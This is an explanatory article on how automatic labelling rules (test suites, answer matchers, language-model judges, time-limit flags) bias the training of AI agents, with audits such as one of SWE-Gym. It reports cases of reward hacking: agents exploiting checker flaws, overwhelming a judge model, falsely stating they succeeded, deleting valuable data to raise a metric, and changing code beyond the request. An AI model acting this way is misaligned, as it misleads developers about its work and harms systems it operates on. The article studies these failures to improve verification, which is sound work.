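# Label bias when an AI agent trains on its own episodes, labelled by automatic rules

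## What it means to train an agent on episodes labelled by rule

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions and observing their results. Most current agents consist of a large language model with access to tools. The model writes a command, a program runs it, and the model reads the output before writing the next command. *E-valuator* (2025), a paper on checking agents' actions, also uses the word "agent" for robots and game-playing programs. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, recorded step by step (many papers write "trajectory" or "rollout"). An agent's policy is its current way of choosing actions. In a language-model agent, the policy depends on the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and on the text the model receives, so a developer can change the policy by changing either.

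Agents can learn from their own episodes if something marks which ones went well. People are too slow and too expensive to read them all, so developers usually use an automatic procedure, such as a test suite, a string comparison, a flag that the software sets when an episode ends, or sometimes a second language model that acts as a judge. Here, "labelling rule" means any such procedure, which much of the literature calls a "verifier". Labelling rules mislabel some episodes. When these mistakes follow a pattern, they consistently skew the training data that the agent learns from. This skew is label bias.

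### The training loop

The current policy attempts a batch of tasks, and the rule labels the episodes. A training procedure then changes the policy so that behaviour with good labels becomes more likely, and the new policy produces the next batch. A labelling mistake in one round therefore changes what the agent does in the next, which in turn changes which labelling mistakes can occur. This differs from training on a fixed dataset, where a mislabelled photograph has no effect on the other photographs or their labels.

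Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026), in *Survival is the Only Reward*, built an unusually simple version of this setup. Their agent wrote code to free up disk space in a simulated network of computers. The software ran the code, measured the change in usable space, recorded the result, and kept only the behaviours that produced a net gain. After about 4,500 records, the researchers fine-tuned the model on them (continued its training on this small, specific dataset) and replaced the old model with the new one. In one line of models, the first round of fine-tuning raised the space freed per run from about 3.7 to 17 gigabytes.

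An agent trained under this design can still optimise a mere proxy for success, though Dodgson and colleagues argue that it cannot. Free disk space is only a measurement, and a script can increase it by deleting something valuable. Their agents sometimes damaged the simulated network so badly that the software had to generate a new one, and the rule did not penalise this damage.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, retrains its Composer model in a cycle that takes about five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In each cycle, the company serves a version of the model to users, converts their reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, runs regression tests and deploys the result.

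### What the rules mark

Most rules label an episode by whether the agent succeeded at the task. In SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks from public software projects, the agent sees a bug report and the code but not the tests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that a patch earns 1 if it passes the tests that the original code failed and still passes the ones that the original code passed, and 0 otherwise. Rules in robotics are more varied. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 ways of checking robots. Some of the rule-based ones check whether the final state of a simulation meets a condition. Others score the whole movement against a formal specification. If the gripper has to close within 0.25 metres of the table, closing at 0.1 metres gives a positive score and closing at 0.3 metres a negative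 one.

Rules also mark how an episode ended. *Handling Time Limits*, a page in the manual for the widely used training environment library Gymnasium, distinguishes termination, where the task itself reaches an end such as success or a fall, from truncation, where an outside limit stops the run. Older versions of the library reported both with a single "done" signal. *DeepSWE Preview*, which describes a training recipe for a coding agent, leaves truncated episodes out of the update, meaning any that reach the maximum text length, a 20-minute timeout or the maximum number of steps.

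Other labels apply to single events. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) uses each tool's response to determine whether the agent's call was valid, and adds the share of valid calls to the training signal. *AgentHER* (2026) includes a detector that sorts failed episodes into types such as "tool error" or "hallucination" by matching their text against keyword lists, and assigns a higher severity score when there are more matches. This could produce systematic errors, since an agent that merely reads a log file full of error messages could get the same tag as an agent that caused them.

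Developers put the labels to three uses:

- Imitation: the developer fine-tunes the agent on those of its own episodes that the rule accepts. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), for instance, an episode qualifies if the success flag is set and a separate permission check would have allowed every tool call.
- Reinforcement learning: the agent attempts the same task several times, each attempt receives an advantage (how much better its label was than the group's average), and training makes high-advantage episodes more likely and low-advantage ones less likely.
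- Memory: the weights stay as they are, and the system writes down lessons from past episodes and shows them to the agent later. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, have a language model judge each episode a success or a failure, and store strategies from the successes and warnings from the failures.

### Kinds of error

The true outcome of an episode is whether it did what the designer wanted, regardless of how the rule labels it. A false positive is a failed episode that the rule marks as a success. Zhang and colleagues found one in pandas, a data-analysis library, where a patch passed every test while ignoring one of a function's arguments. A false negative is a successful episode that the rule marks as a failure. Their example comes from the software project DVC, where a test relies on a private method and a private flag that don't appear in the bug report, so a patch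 that fixes the bug another way fails the test.

Training relies on a rule because the true outcome is seldom available. Researchers who study labelling errors therefore need an oracle, a trusted but resource-intensive source of true outcomes. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, used only arithmetic, where a program can compute the right answer. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), on testing checkers for flaws before training starts, uses a stricter checker instead, so a false-positive rate of zero there applies only to the cases that the test generated.

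With an oracle one can compare measured success, the share of episodes that the rule accepts, with true success, the share that really succeed. One can also compute how well the rule separates the two classes. The usual summary is Youden's index:

J = (acceptance rate on true successes) − (acceptance rate on failures)

A perfect rule has J = 1, a rule that ignores the outcome has J = 0, and a rule with negative J is more likely to accept a failure than a success. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) show why J is popular. If the errors depend only on the true outcome, the average label equals the false-positive rate plus J times the true outcome (counted as 1 or 0). The false-positive rate is constant, so it cancels when training compares episodes with one another, leaving the correct signal multiplied by J.

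A random error depends only on the true outcome, and researchers usually simulate it by flipping labels at a fixed rate. A systematic error depends on some feature of the task or the episode, such as a format or a keyword, called its trigger. Egashira and colleagues point out that the rates of false positives and false negatives stay constant through training under random error but can change under systematic error, because the policy may learn to produce the trigger or to avoid it. A J measured at one point in training may therefore not apply to a later version of the policy.

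Some systematic false positives offer the policy little benefit. Gupta and Joshi report a mathematics checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or larger, but an agent must nearly solve the problem to benefit from this error. An exploitable error is a systematic false positive whose trigger the policy can produce often enough to be rewarded for it. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for agents in changing environments, reports an example from using its checker as a training reward. The agent learned to write outputs that overwhelmed the language model inside the checker, which then accepted failures. An extra check on style addressed the problem. The agent doesn't have to intend to exploit the error, because once it produces the trigger and is rewarded, training makes it produce the trigger more often.

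### Wrong verdicts and wrong criteria

A rule gives a wrong verdict when it misapplies the right criterion. For example, if the designer wants correct answers and the answer key has "1/2", a string comparison will reject an agent's answer of "0.5".

A rule can also work exactly as written but use a criterion that isn't what the designer wanted, which the literature calls reward misspecification. Zhang and colleagues give an example, again from pandas. The bug report calls for a warning about an outdated kind of input but doesn't specify the wording. The hidden test passes only if the warning repeats, word for word, the sentence that the project's developers later wrote. In one group of eight attempts, every patch added the warning. The two that happened to reproduce the sentence passed, and four others failed on this test alone. The test is a reasonable check on the finished software, but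 as a label it separates patches by information that the agent never had.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) splits the problem for coding tasks into whether the instruction expresses what the task's author wanted and whether the tests match the instruction. A fault in either the instruction or the tests produces false labels, even if every test runs perfectly. The team built an automatic judge to look for such faults, and it was considerably better at detecting unclear instructions than at detecting tests that did not match the instruction.

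Wrong verdicts and wrong criteria need different repairs. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, with a language model checking each answer against a list of criteria. They isolated wrong verdicts by comparing this judge with a panel of three stronger models using the same list, and wrong criteria by comparing judges that had the list with judges that didn't. Because the panel also consists of language models, the first comparison measures agreement with better judges, not correctness. A stronger training judge removed most of the wrong verdicts but did not make up for the flawed criteria. Judges without a list still preferred the model as it was before training, because the lists mostly rewarded answers for including things, and the trained model's answers had become more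 complete but less accurate and less concise.

The boundary between a wrong verdict and a weak criterion is not always sharp. When the tests passed the patch that ignored an argument, they returned a wrong verdict if the criterion was "the function works", but correctly applied a weak criterion if it was "these tests pass". The distinction makes no difference to the training data. A checker that rejects one number format and a test that requires one particular sentence both bias the data towards a surface feature, so label bias can come from either kind of fault.

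### A hundred invented episodes

Later sections also use the following invented example. An agent makes 100 attempts at a set of tasks. Fifty truly succeed. Five fail by using the same recognisable shortcut, which the rule labels as success. In a coding task, the shortcut might be suppressing an error message instead of fixing the fault. The other 45 fail in ordinary, unrelated ways.

| True outcome | Episodes | Accepted by the rule | Acceptance rate |
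|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 50 | 28 | 56% |
| Failure by the shortcut | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Ordinary failure | 45 | about 1 | about 2% |
| All episodes | 100 | 33 | 33% |

Measured success is 33% and true success is 50%, so the rule understates the agent's success. The rule accepts 56% of the successes and 10% of the failures (5 of 50), which gives J = 0.56 − 0.10 = 0.46. Of the 33 accepted episodes, 5 (about 15%) are actually failures.

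The rule accepts 80% of the episodes that use the shortcut (second row) but only 56% of the honest successes, so the most reliable way to get an episode accepted is to fail by using the shortcut. This is a more serious problem than the 22 good episodes that the rule discards, although the totals alone would suggest that its main fault is strictness.

Suppose instead that the five false positives were spread evenly across all 50 failures. Every failure, including the shortcut, would then have a 10% chance of acceptance. Measured success would still be 33%, J would still be 0.46, and 5 of the 33 accepted episodes would still be wrong. But no type of failure would be accepted more often than success, so training would not favour any of them. The shortcut makes up 5% of all episodes and, with the errors concentrated, 12% of the accepted ones, a share that would fall below 2% if the errors were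 spread out. With the errors concentrated, a policy that used only the shortcut would reach a measured success of 80% and a true success of zero under the same rule, if the shortcut worked as well on every task.

False negatives can cluster as well. The agent loses useful data even if the 22 rejected successes are a random sample. If they are all the successes in which it phrased a message differently from the answer key, it also learns to use the key's phrasing.

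Experiments support the point about concentration. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a rule that accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right one. They then halved the range so that it accepted near misses on one side only. The second rule began with fewer false positives but produced worse models, apparently because it consistently pushed them towards either overestimating or underestimating. Gupta and Joshi also conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. Most of their evidence comes from mathematics problems and from one family of models, Alibaba's Qwen, so it is firmer for single answers than for agents that take many steps.

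## How often rules that check the result are wrong

A result check judges an episode only by what it left behind, such as a final answer, the state of a website or a changed program. Studies of these checks usually report recall and precision. Recall is the share of true successes that the rule accepts, which is also the first term of J. Precision is the share of accepted episodes that truly succeeded. In the invented example, recall is 56% and precision is 85% (28 of 33).

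Precision depends on the agent as well as the rule. Suppose the invented rule still accepts 56% of successes and 10% of failures, but a weaker agent succeeds in only 10 of 100 attempts. The rule then accepts about 6 successes and 9 failures, so precision drops to 38%. Precision measured on one agent is therefore a poor guide to the quality of another agent's labels.

### Matching an answer against a key

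Mathematics questions with a single final answer are the simplest case. An answer matcher first extracts the final answer from the response, for example by finding the expression that the model put in a box at the end. It then normalises the spacing and formatting of this answer and the one in the key, and tests whether the two are equivalent, either as strings or as mathematical expressions. Matchers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, because any of these steps can fail on a correct answer, whereas a wrong answer passes only if it happens to match the key.

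Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often such rules are wrong. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets that developers use for training, had several models answer them, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether each answer agreed with the answer key. To check GPT-4o, they had two people label 1,000 examples. Its judgments agreed closely with the human labels, with a kappa of 0.93 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

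They then ran three widely used matchers on the answers of one strong reasoning model. The matcher in the training library Verl mostly compares strings. The matchers from the Qwen team and Hugging Face also interpret LaTeX, the code in which models write formulas, so they recognise more equivalent expressions. The table gives each matcher's recall, including on a fifth collection that covers fields such as physics and finance.

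| Question collection | Verl | Qwen-Math | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepScaleR | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| ORZ-Math | 89% | 94% | 95% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 35% | 58% | 47% |

Precision was 98% or higher in every cell, so an answer that these matchers accept is almost certainly right. On general science, however, they reject about half of the right answers or more.

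Some of the rejected answers differ from the key only in notation. One key used the symbol for the number of ways to choose four items from *n*, and the model wrote out the formula. Other wrong rejections are harder to fix by adding rules. In a question about an angle, the key had π/4 and the model answered 45°. The numbers π/4 and 45 are not equal, and only someone who knows that the question asks for an angle can tell that the answers agree.

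Recall also fell as the answering model got stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the harder questions that only strong models solve, where the matchers misjudge answers more often. A matcher that works well at the start of training may therefore reject more of the agent's correct answers later.

Many of the errors come from how an answer is written rather than from its mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which four configurations of common matchers checked the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key, and accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. In one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answer formats it was supposed to handle. Two groups that both train "with a maths checker" may therefore be using quite different labels.

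Gupta and Joshi also cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, of which 38.5% were correct. That figure is compatible with high recall. If an agent answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the matcher has a recall of 95%, the matcher rejects 4 or 5 correct answers along with the 10 wrong ones, so about 31% of the rejected answers are correct. This share grows as the agent improves.

The answer key that a rule checks against can be wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, contain errors, and so do 62% of the annotations in a sample of database questions. With a wrong key, the rule rejects the right answer and accepts any answer that repeats the key's mistake.

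A language model can recheck the answers that the matcher rejects. When Huang and colleagues added a small model trained for this purpose to the Hugging Face matcher, recall on Skywork-OR1 rose from 88% to 98%, while precision stayed at 98%. These figures come from a fixed set of answers, and some models that had done well on that set accepted wrong answers that policies learned to produce during training.

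### Checking a web task

A website task can usually be completed in more ways than a mathematics question. Benchmarks for web agents check the result by comparing the agent's reply with a stored string, running a small program over the final page, querying an image on that page, or comparing the final web address with the expected one. The person who writes these checks for a task seldom anticipates every acceptable outcome.

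*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compares such rules with expert judgment. Its 1,302 episodes come from agents built on four language models, working on 351 tasks from five existing benchmarks. Six researchers with experience of web agents reviewed each episode's screenshots, actions and stated reasoning, and recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it risked unintended side effects, and whether it got stuck in a loop. A second annotator relabelled one agent's episodes on one benchmark and agreed about success in 89.3% of them, so the experts' labels are also open to dispute.

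Against these labels, the benchmarks' own rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%, close to the figures in the invented example. In one task, the agent had to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. It replied in a full sentence that the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park. The rule accepted only the exact string "Acadia National Park", so it marked the episode as a failure.

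The rules did not underrate all agents equally. On WebArena, a benchmark that runs its own copies of shops, forums and similar sites, the experts and the rule arrived at these success rates:

| Agent built on | Experts | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% |

The rule underestimates the Claude agent's success rate by 24 points and the Llama agent's by only 4, and it ranks Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts rank them the other way round. Random error could not easily produce this pattern. Something about the stronger agents' episodes must cause more rejections, perhaps a habit of replying in full sentences or the kinds of task that only they complete. Training on these labels would teach an agent to avoid that feature, whatever it is.

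### Asking a language model to judge

Lù and colleagues tested twelve judges built on language models on the same episodes. These erred in the opposite direction, by accepting failed episodes. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. For every judge, more than 30% of the episodes it accepted were failures.

The main weakness was that the judges accepted the agent's false claims. In one episode, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second item in the first row and wrote in its reasoning that it had found the right one, and the judge agreed. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then stated that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the statement as fact. A judge also passed an agent that was told to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the cart. Judges of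 this kind base their verdicts partly on text that the agent wrote, so they can be misled by its claims in a way that a string comparison can't.

Newer judges are much more precise. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, ran judges on 292 of the AgentRewardBench episodes, 32% of which were successful. Each judge estimated the probability that an episode was successful, and an estimate of at least 0.5 counted as accepting it. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the precision, the recall and the number of successes.

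| Judge | Precision | Recall | Acceptance rate on failures | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 89.3% | 54.3% | 3% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 81.1% | 65.2% | 7% | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 77.3% | 63.0% | 8.5% | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9% | 34.8% | 2% | 0.33 |
| Kev-4B | 65.3% | 88.0% | 21.5% | 0.67 |

The four general models in the table now reject too many successful episodes, as the hand-written rules did in 2025. The test may explain part of this strictness, because it gave the judges text but no screenshots, and almost a third of the episodes came from a benchmark whose tasks depend on images. It also cut the agent's reasoning to 400 characters per step and the final page to 12,000 characters. A careful judge can reasonably reject a successful episode if the evidence of success is missing from its input.

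Kev-4B is a small "decision model", which returns probabilities without writing text. It has the highest J in the table, but a third of the episodes it accepts are failures. Only about one in ten of the episodes Opus accepts is a failure, so Opus would be the better choice for a developer who wants to fine-tune an agent on accepted episodes, despite its lower J.

The threshold accounts for much of the difference. The area under the curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.933 for Opus and 0.887 for Kev-4B. Kev-4B's recall fell to 29.3% when Subramanian raised its threshold until its precision matched that of GPT-5.6 with reasoning.

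*SeekJudge* (2026) describes a judge for agents that operate computers and reports an area of 0.935 on AgentRewardBench. With its threshold set to match the false-positive rate of one rival judge, it recognised 70% of successes, compared with the rival's 54%. Matched to a second rival in the same way, it recognised 80%, compared with 72%. A developer can therefore choose to some extent whether a model judge errs towards false positives or false negatives, if the judge returns a score and there are enough labelled episodes to set the threshold.

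All of these judges were poor at detecting side effects. The general models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were between 27% and 34%, though the set contained only 19 episodes with side effects. If an agent completed its task but damaged something on the way, these judges would often label the episode as having no side effects.

Error rates on tasks outside the web vary even more. On a standard set of mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a reward model (a model trained to score answers) accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. A judge without an answer key rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's, presumably because a strong model's mistakes look more convincing.

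Models acting as judges sometimes accept responses that contain no answer. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of responses that were only a single symbol or a stock opening, and OpenAI's o1 accepted 6%. Any policy can write a stock opening, so these errors are easy to exploit.

### Running tests on a program

A test runs a program on chosen inputs and checks the output. It accepts any program that behaves properly on those inputs, even one that fails on all others. We would therefore expect tests to err by accepting wrong programs, and on small programming exercises they do. Gupta and Joshi report that expanding HumanEval's tests 80-fold lowered measured success by up to 28.9%. On MBPP, a similar set of exercises, 15.3% of one model's programs passed the original tests but failed extended ones. On inspection, only about half of such programs were wrong, so the extended tests had also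 introduced false negatives by rejecting correct programs.

Tests for real software also accept wrong work. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs from public projects. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker that could try repeatedly found a patch that passed the tests despite being known to be wrong. This figure measures how often a determined search succeeds, not the share of an ordinary agent's wrong patches that pass.

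SWE-Gym, where hidden tests determine the reward, provides the most detailed picture of both kinds of error: rejecting correct fixes and accepting wrong ones. The tests came with the developers' own fix, and the builders of such collections check only that this fix passes the tests and that the original code fails them. These checks prove that an agent can earn the reward, but not that other correct fixes would earn it or that wrong ones wouldn't.

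### The SWE-Gym audit

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues published an audit of the 2,265 usable SWE-Gym tasks. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, each as both a rater and a coding agent.

They searched for false negatives one assertion at a time. An assertion is a single check inside a test, for instance that an error message matches a certain text. Both models read every assertion in the tests that a fix must turn from failing to passing, along with the bug report, the reference fix and the relevant code. The models did not see how often agents had solved the task. An assertion was marked as suspect if either model judged that it might reject a correct patch.

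For each suspect assertion, the coding agents wrote a "witness", a patch that follows the bug report but departs from the reference fix in the suspect detail, and ran the tests on it. The task received a false-negative verdict only if the witness failed that assertion and the model that wrote it considered it a reasonable reading of the report. On 374 tasks, mostly ones where the models disagreed or were unsure, each model also reviewed the other's witness and the two debated, which cleared 171 of the tasks. Running the tests shows whether a patch fails them, but whether the patch is reasonable remains a model's opinion.

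To count false positives, the researchers collected patches that had passed and had both models classify each as correct or incorrect. A patch counted as a false positive only if both models classified it as incorrect and a counterexample confirmed this. The counterexample had to be a script that gave the same output on the original code and the reference fix but a different output on the patched code. This method detects patches that break something that used to work, but not patches that fix only part of the bug, so the count leaves those out.

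Of the 2,001 tasks whose assertions the models judged, 1,091 (55%) received a false-negative verdict. About half of these verdicts involved behaviour not requested in the bug report. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth of them.

One case comes from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services. According to the bug report, removing a permission that doesn't exist raises no error. The test requires an error with a particular message, which the bug report doesn't give. The base model, Qwen3.5-9B, solved this task in none of eight attempts, and in seven of eight after the researchers added one sentence with the wording of the message.

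Repairs of this kind are also a way to test the verdicts. Across 154 repaired tasks, the base model succeeded an average of 2.1 more times out of eight. The average did not change on 92 tasks that the researchers measured again without changing them. The rise may slightly overstate how often the verdicts were wrong, because an added requirement can also be a hint. In one task, the added requirement had to name the function that the test calls, which also showed the agent where to make the fix.

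Two of the researchers checked a sample of 105 items without seeing the verdicts.

- Of 45 suspect assertions, both people agreed in 33 cases that neither the report nor the code settles what the assertion demands. This included all 8 from tasks that the base model never solved and 25 of the 37 from tasks that it sometimes solved.
- Of 30 assertions that the models had not suspected, one person found 3 unsettled and the other found 1.
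- Of 15 patches that the audit counted as false positives, one person judged 10 to be wrong and the other 12.

The models thus missed few false negatives but flagged tasks somewhat too often. When the researchers ran the full procedure on 79 randomly chosen cleared tasks, they found a false negative in only 2.

### Unsolved tasks and mislabelled tasks

Faulty tests are more common among tasks that agents fail. Zhang and colleagues sorted tasks by how many of the base model's eight attempts passed. In a training set of 512 original tasks, 74% of those that the model never solved had a test that rejects correct fixes, against 20% of those that it sometimes solved. The shares are 68% and 13% if only verdicts confirmed by both models are counted. An earlier project in which people labelled the same collection found a similar contrast, 61% against 21%. When no attempt passes, the test is usually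 faulty, so the task may not be as hard as the pass rate suggests.

False positives are spread more evenly across difficulty levels. Of 1,854 distinct patches that passed on audited tasks, 26.1% were wrong by the counterexample rule, and the share was between 19% and 36% at every level. The true figure could be lower, because the human checkers disagreed with some of the verdicts, or higher, because another 37.3% of the patches were undetermined and the rule misses incomplete fixes.

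Not all of these errors influence the agent. The researchers used reinforcement learning with a group of eight attempts per task. If all eight receive the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the group has no effect on the policy. Only a group with mixed rewards "carries gradient", meaning that it changes the weights.

When a task has a faulty test and the model never solved it, all eight attempts almost always score zero. These tasks made up 11.1% of all groups in training but only 0.9% of the groups that carried gradient, so they waste computing time and the agent learns almost nothing from them. Faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved made up 16.6% of the tasks and 19.5% of the groups that carried gradient, so tests that reject correct work scored about a fifth of the groups the agent learned from.

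The researchers removed the suspect assertions from these tests and re-ran the attempts that had received no reward. They could do this completely for 20 of the sometimes-solved tasks, and 30% of the failed attempts then passed. Of the 49 groups that produced a gradient on these tasks, 26 contained at least one such attempt. In those groups, training made a patch less likely even though it had failed only on requirements judged unfair in the audit.

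Faulty never-solved tasks rarely carry gradient, but when they do, training can reinforce the wrong behaviour. Another moto task asks for a change to one function, but the hidden test also requires a change to a second function that the report never mentions. Of 40 attempts during training, 30 failed only the test of the second function. Only one attempt changed the second function, and it was also the only one to earn a reward, so the update favoured doing more than the user asked.

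A common recipe drops tasks that the model never solves. On the original training set, this would remove 40% of the tasks with false negatives, but only 4% of the gradient-carrying groups that come from such tasks. The faulty tasks that shape the policy would therefore stay in the training set.

### Training on audited tasks

To measure the effect on the finished agent, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on several sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. The original set came from SWE-Gym, with only duplicates and obviously defective tasks removed. For the filtered set, they replaced the 77 never-solved tasks with tasks that the model sometimes solved. For the audited set, they left out or repaired the tasks with false negatives and matched the difficulty of the original set. They then tested the agents on bugs from other projects. The table shows the share of attempts that resolved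 the bug.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2% | 53.8% | |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% | +1.4 points |
| Filtered | 61.3% | 51.4% | +0.9 points |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% | +3.9 points |
| Audited, with added tests | 62.6% | 57.3% | +4.5 points |

Training on the audited tasks gave scores 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than training on the original tasks. These differences are small for three runs, and the runs' scores overlap on each benchmark alone. Averaged over both benchmarks, however, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on original tasks.

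The evidence on the filter is weaker. One filtered run did badly on SWE-bench Pro. Without that run, the filtered set's gain would be 2.3 points, slightly more than the original set's but still less than the audited set's. The safe conclusion is that filtering did not match the audit's gain.

The table may understate the difference for a developer who trains for a fixed time, because it uses the version from each run that scored best on a separate set of 100 development tasks. On those tasks, agents trained on the original set peaked at 52.5% after 30 of the 80 training steps and then fell to 48.0%, while agents trained on the audited set finished at 53.0%.

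The audit made two changes that could each explain the gain, and the experiment can't separate their effects. It removed tests that reject correct fixes, which made up a fifth of the useful signal in the original set. It also replaced impossible tasks with hard ones that the agent could sometimes solve. These hard tasks supplied 6.9% of the gradient-carrying groups, compared with 2.6% from the never-solved tasks in the original set.

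Reward during training was highest on the filtered tasks, at 60.6%, compared with 57.8% on the audited tasks and 52.1% on the original ones. A developer who looked only at this reward would have wrongly chosen the filtered set, which showed no advantage over the original set on new bugs.

The last row of the table concerns false positives. The researchers turned their counterexamples into 493 new tests on 143 of the audited tasks, and reward on those tasks fell by about 13 points. The drop came almost entirely from stricter marking. Reward fell by about as much when the researchers applied the new tests to patches from agents that had never trained with them. Agents trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often in the two runs that allowed the comparison, and results on the held-out benchmarks did not change detectably.

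False positives may still be harmful despite this null result. The new tests caught only a quarter of the wrong patches that had passed, so most of the faulty reward remained. The held-out benchmarks also use tests that accept wrong patches, so an agent that had learned to write fewer such patches would not score higher for it. Another project, Arctic-SWE, reported a gain from stronger tests on 4,889 tasks whose original tests it had found too loose, but that result comes from single training runs.

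### What decides the direction of the error

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a rule is too strict or too lenient depends on what it tests and who built it. Knowing only that a rule is called a "matcher", "test" or "judge" is therefore not enough to predict which way it will err.

A rule that compares the result with one example of success, such as an answer key or a test that requires the developers' own wording, tends to reject other ways of succeeding. A rule that checks for a sign of success tends to accept anything that shows the sign. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which models had to work out a general rule from examples. The checker was an ordinary deterministic program, which people usually expect to be strict, but it tested only whether the examples came out with the right labels. Models learned to list the labels one by one, and one model did so on up to 74%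 of the hard tasks.

A test's errors depend on who wrote it, because each author knows some things and overlooks others. Developers who write a test alongside their own fix know what they called the helper function and how they phrased the warning, and can easily put those details into the test. They also write the test to catch the bug they are fixing, and have no reason to foresee how an agent might break neighbouring code. This would explain why SWE-Gym's tests both reject correct patches and accept wrong ones. Language models make different mistakes when they write tests. In one audit in Gupta and Joshi's survey, models wrote new tests to reject wrong patches, and 61.9% of the time the tests were defective and rejected the reference fix.

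When Zhang and colleagues added their own tests, they guarded against this by keeping a new test only if it accepted the reference fix and every passing patch that the audit had not counted as a false positive. They also dropped tests that later rejected a training patch on which the two models disagreed. These precautions removed much of the benefit. In one task from pydantic, a library for checking data, five of the seven distinct patches that passed were wrong, and the researchers had a counterexample for each. Four of the five resulting tests failed the acceptance conditions because they rejected some other patch whose correctness was in dispute. The remaining test catches one of the five wrong patches.

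## Labels taken from how an episode ends, and episodes left out

Some episodes stop before they produce a result to check. The training software then records only whether the agent ran out of time, resigned, or did something that made the software discard the episode. These records act as labels, because training treats an episode differently depending on its record. They can be wrong, and the mistakes are usually systematic because the way an episode ends depends on what the agent did.

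### Time limits

Many reinforcement learning methods, especially in robotics and games, train a value estimate alongside the policy. It predicts the total reward that the agent will collect from a given state onwards, with each further step of delay shrinking a reward by a discount factor γ. After every step, the method moves its estimate for the current state towards a target:

target = r + γ × (1 − d) × V(s′)

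Here r is the reward for the step, V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state, and d is the end-of-episode flag, which is 1 if the episode has ended and 0 otherwise. When d is 1, only r remains, because an agent that has crashed or finished can receive no more reward.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it keeps a pole upright, and γ is 0.99. If it could balance the pole forever, its discounted future reward would be 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which adds up to 100. If a time limit stops the run while the pole is still upright, setting d = 0 gives the correct target for the last step, 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. Setting d = 1 marks the timeout as a true ending and reduces the target to 1, which has the same effect as a penalty of 99 for lasting until the limit.

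The error spreads to other steps because the method averages the targets of states that look alike. If every step looks the same and the agent always reaches the step limit, the estimate settles at about 91 when the limit is 1,000 steps and about 50 when it is 100.

This error mainly affects good agents. An agent that drops the pole after 20 steps never reaches the limit, so all its flags are correct. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) reports the consequence in simulated walking robots. Standard agents often did as well at first as agents that could see the remaining time, but then stopped improving. The paper attributes this to timeouts becoming more frequent as the agents got better. In a task where each step gives a reward of −1, the bias would be in the opposite direction. The true value of wandering forever is −100, but a false ending gives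 a target of −1, so stalling looks better than it is.

If the time limit is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues recommend giving the agent the remaining time as an input. With that input, their simulated one-legged robot learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, because falling afterwards was not penalised. If the limit is only a convenience for training, they keep V(s′) in the target at timeouts, which they call partial-episode bootstrapping. A robot trained this way on 200-step episodes could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. The correction relies on V(s′) being a reasonable estimate, so the agent must have explored enough of the states where timeouts occur.

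Wrong flags do extra harm when a developer stores old episodes and trains on them again. How often a state leads to a timeout depends on the policy, so the stored flags go out of date as the policy changes. In a small grid puzzle, a standard agent performed much worse with a larger store of past experience, but the size of the store had almost no effect when V(s′) was kept at timeouts.

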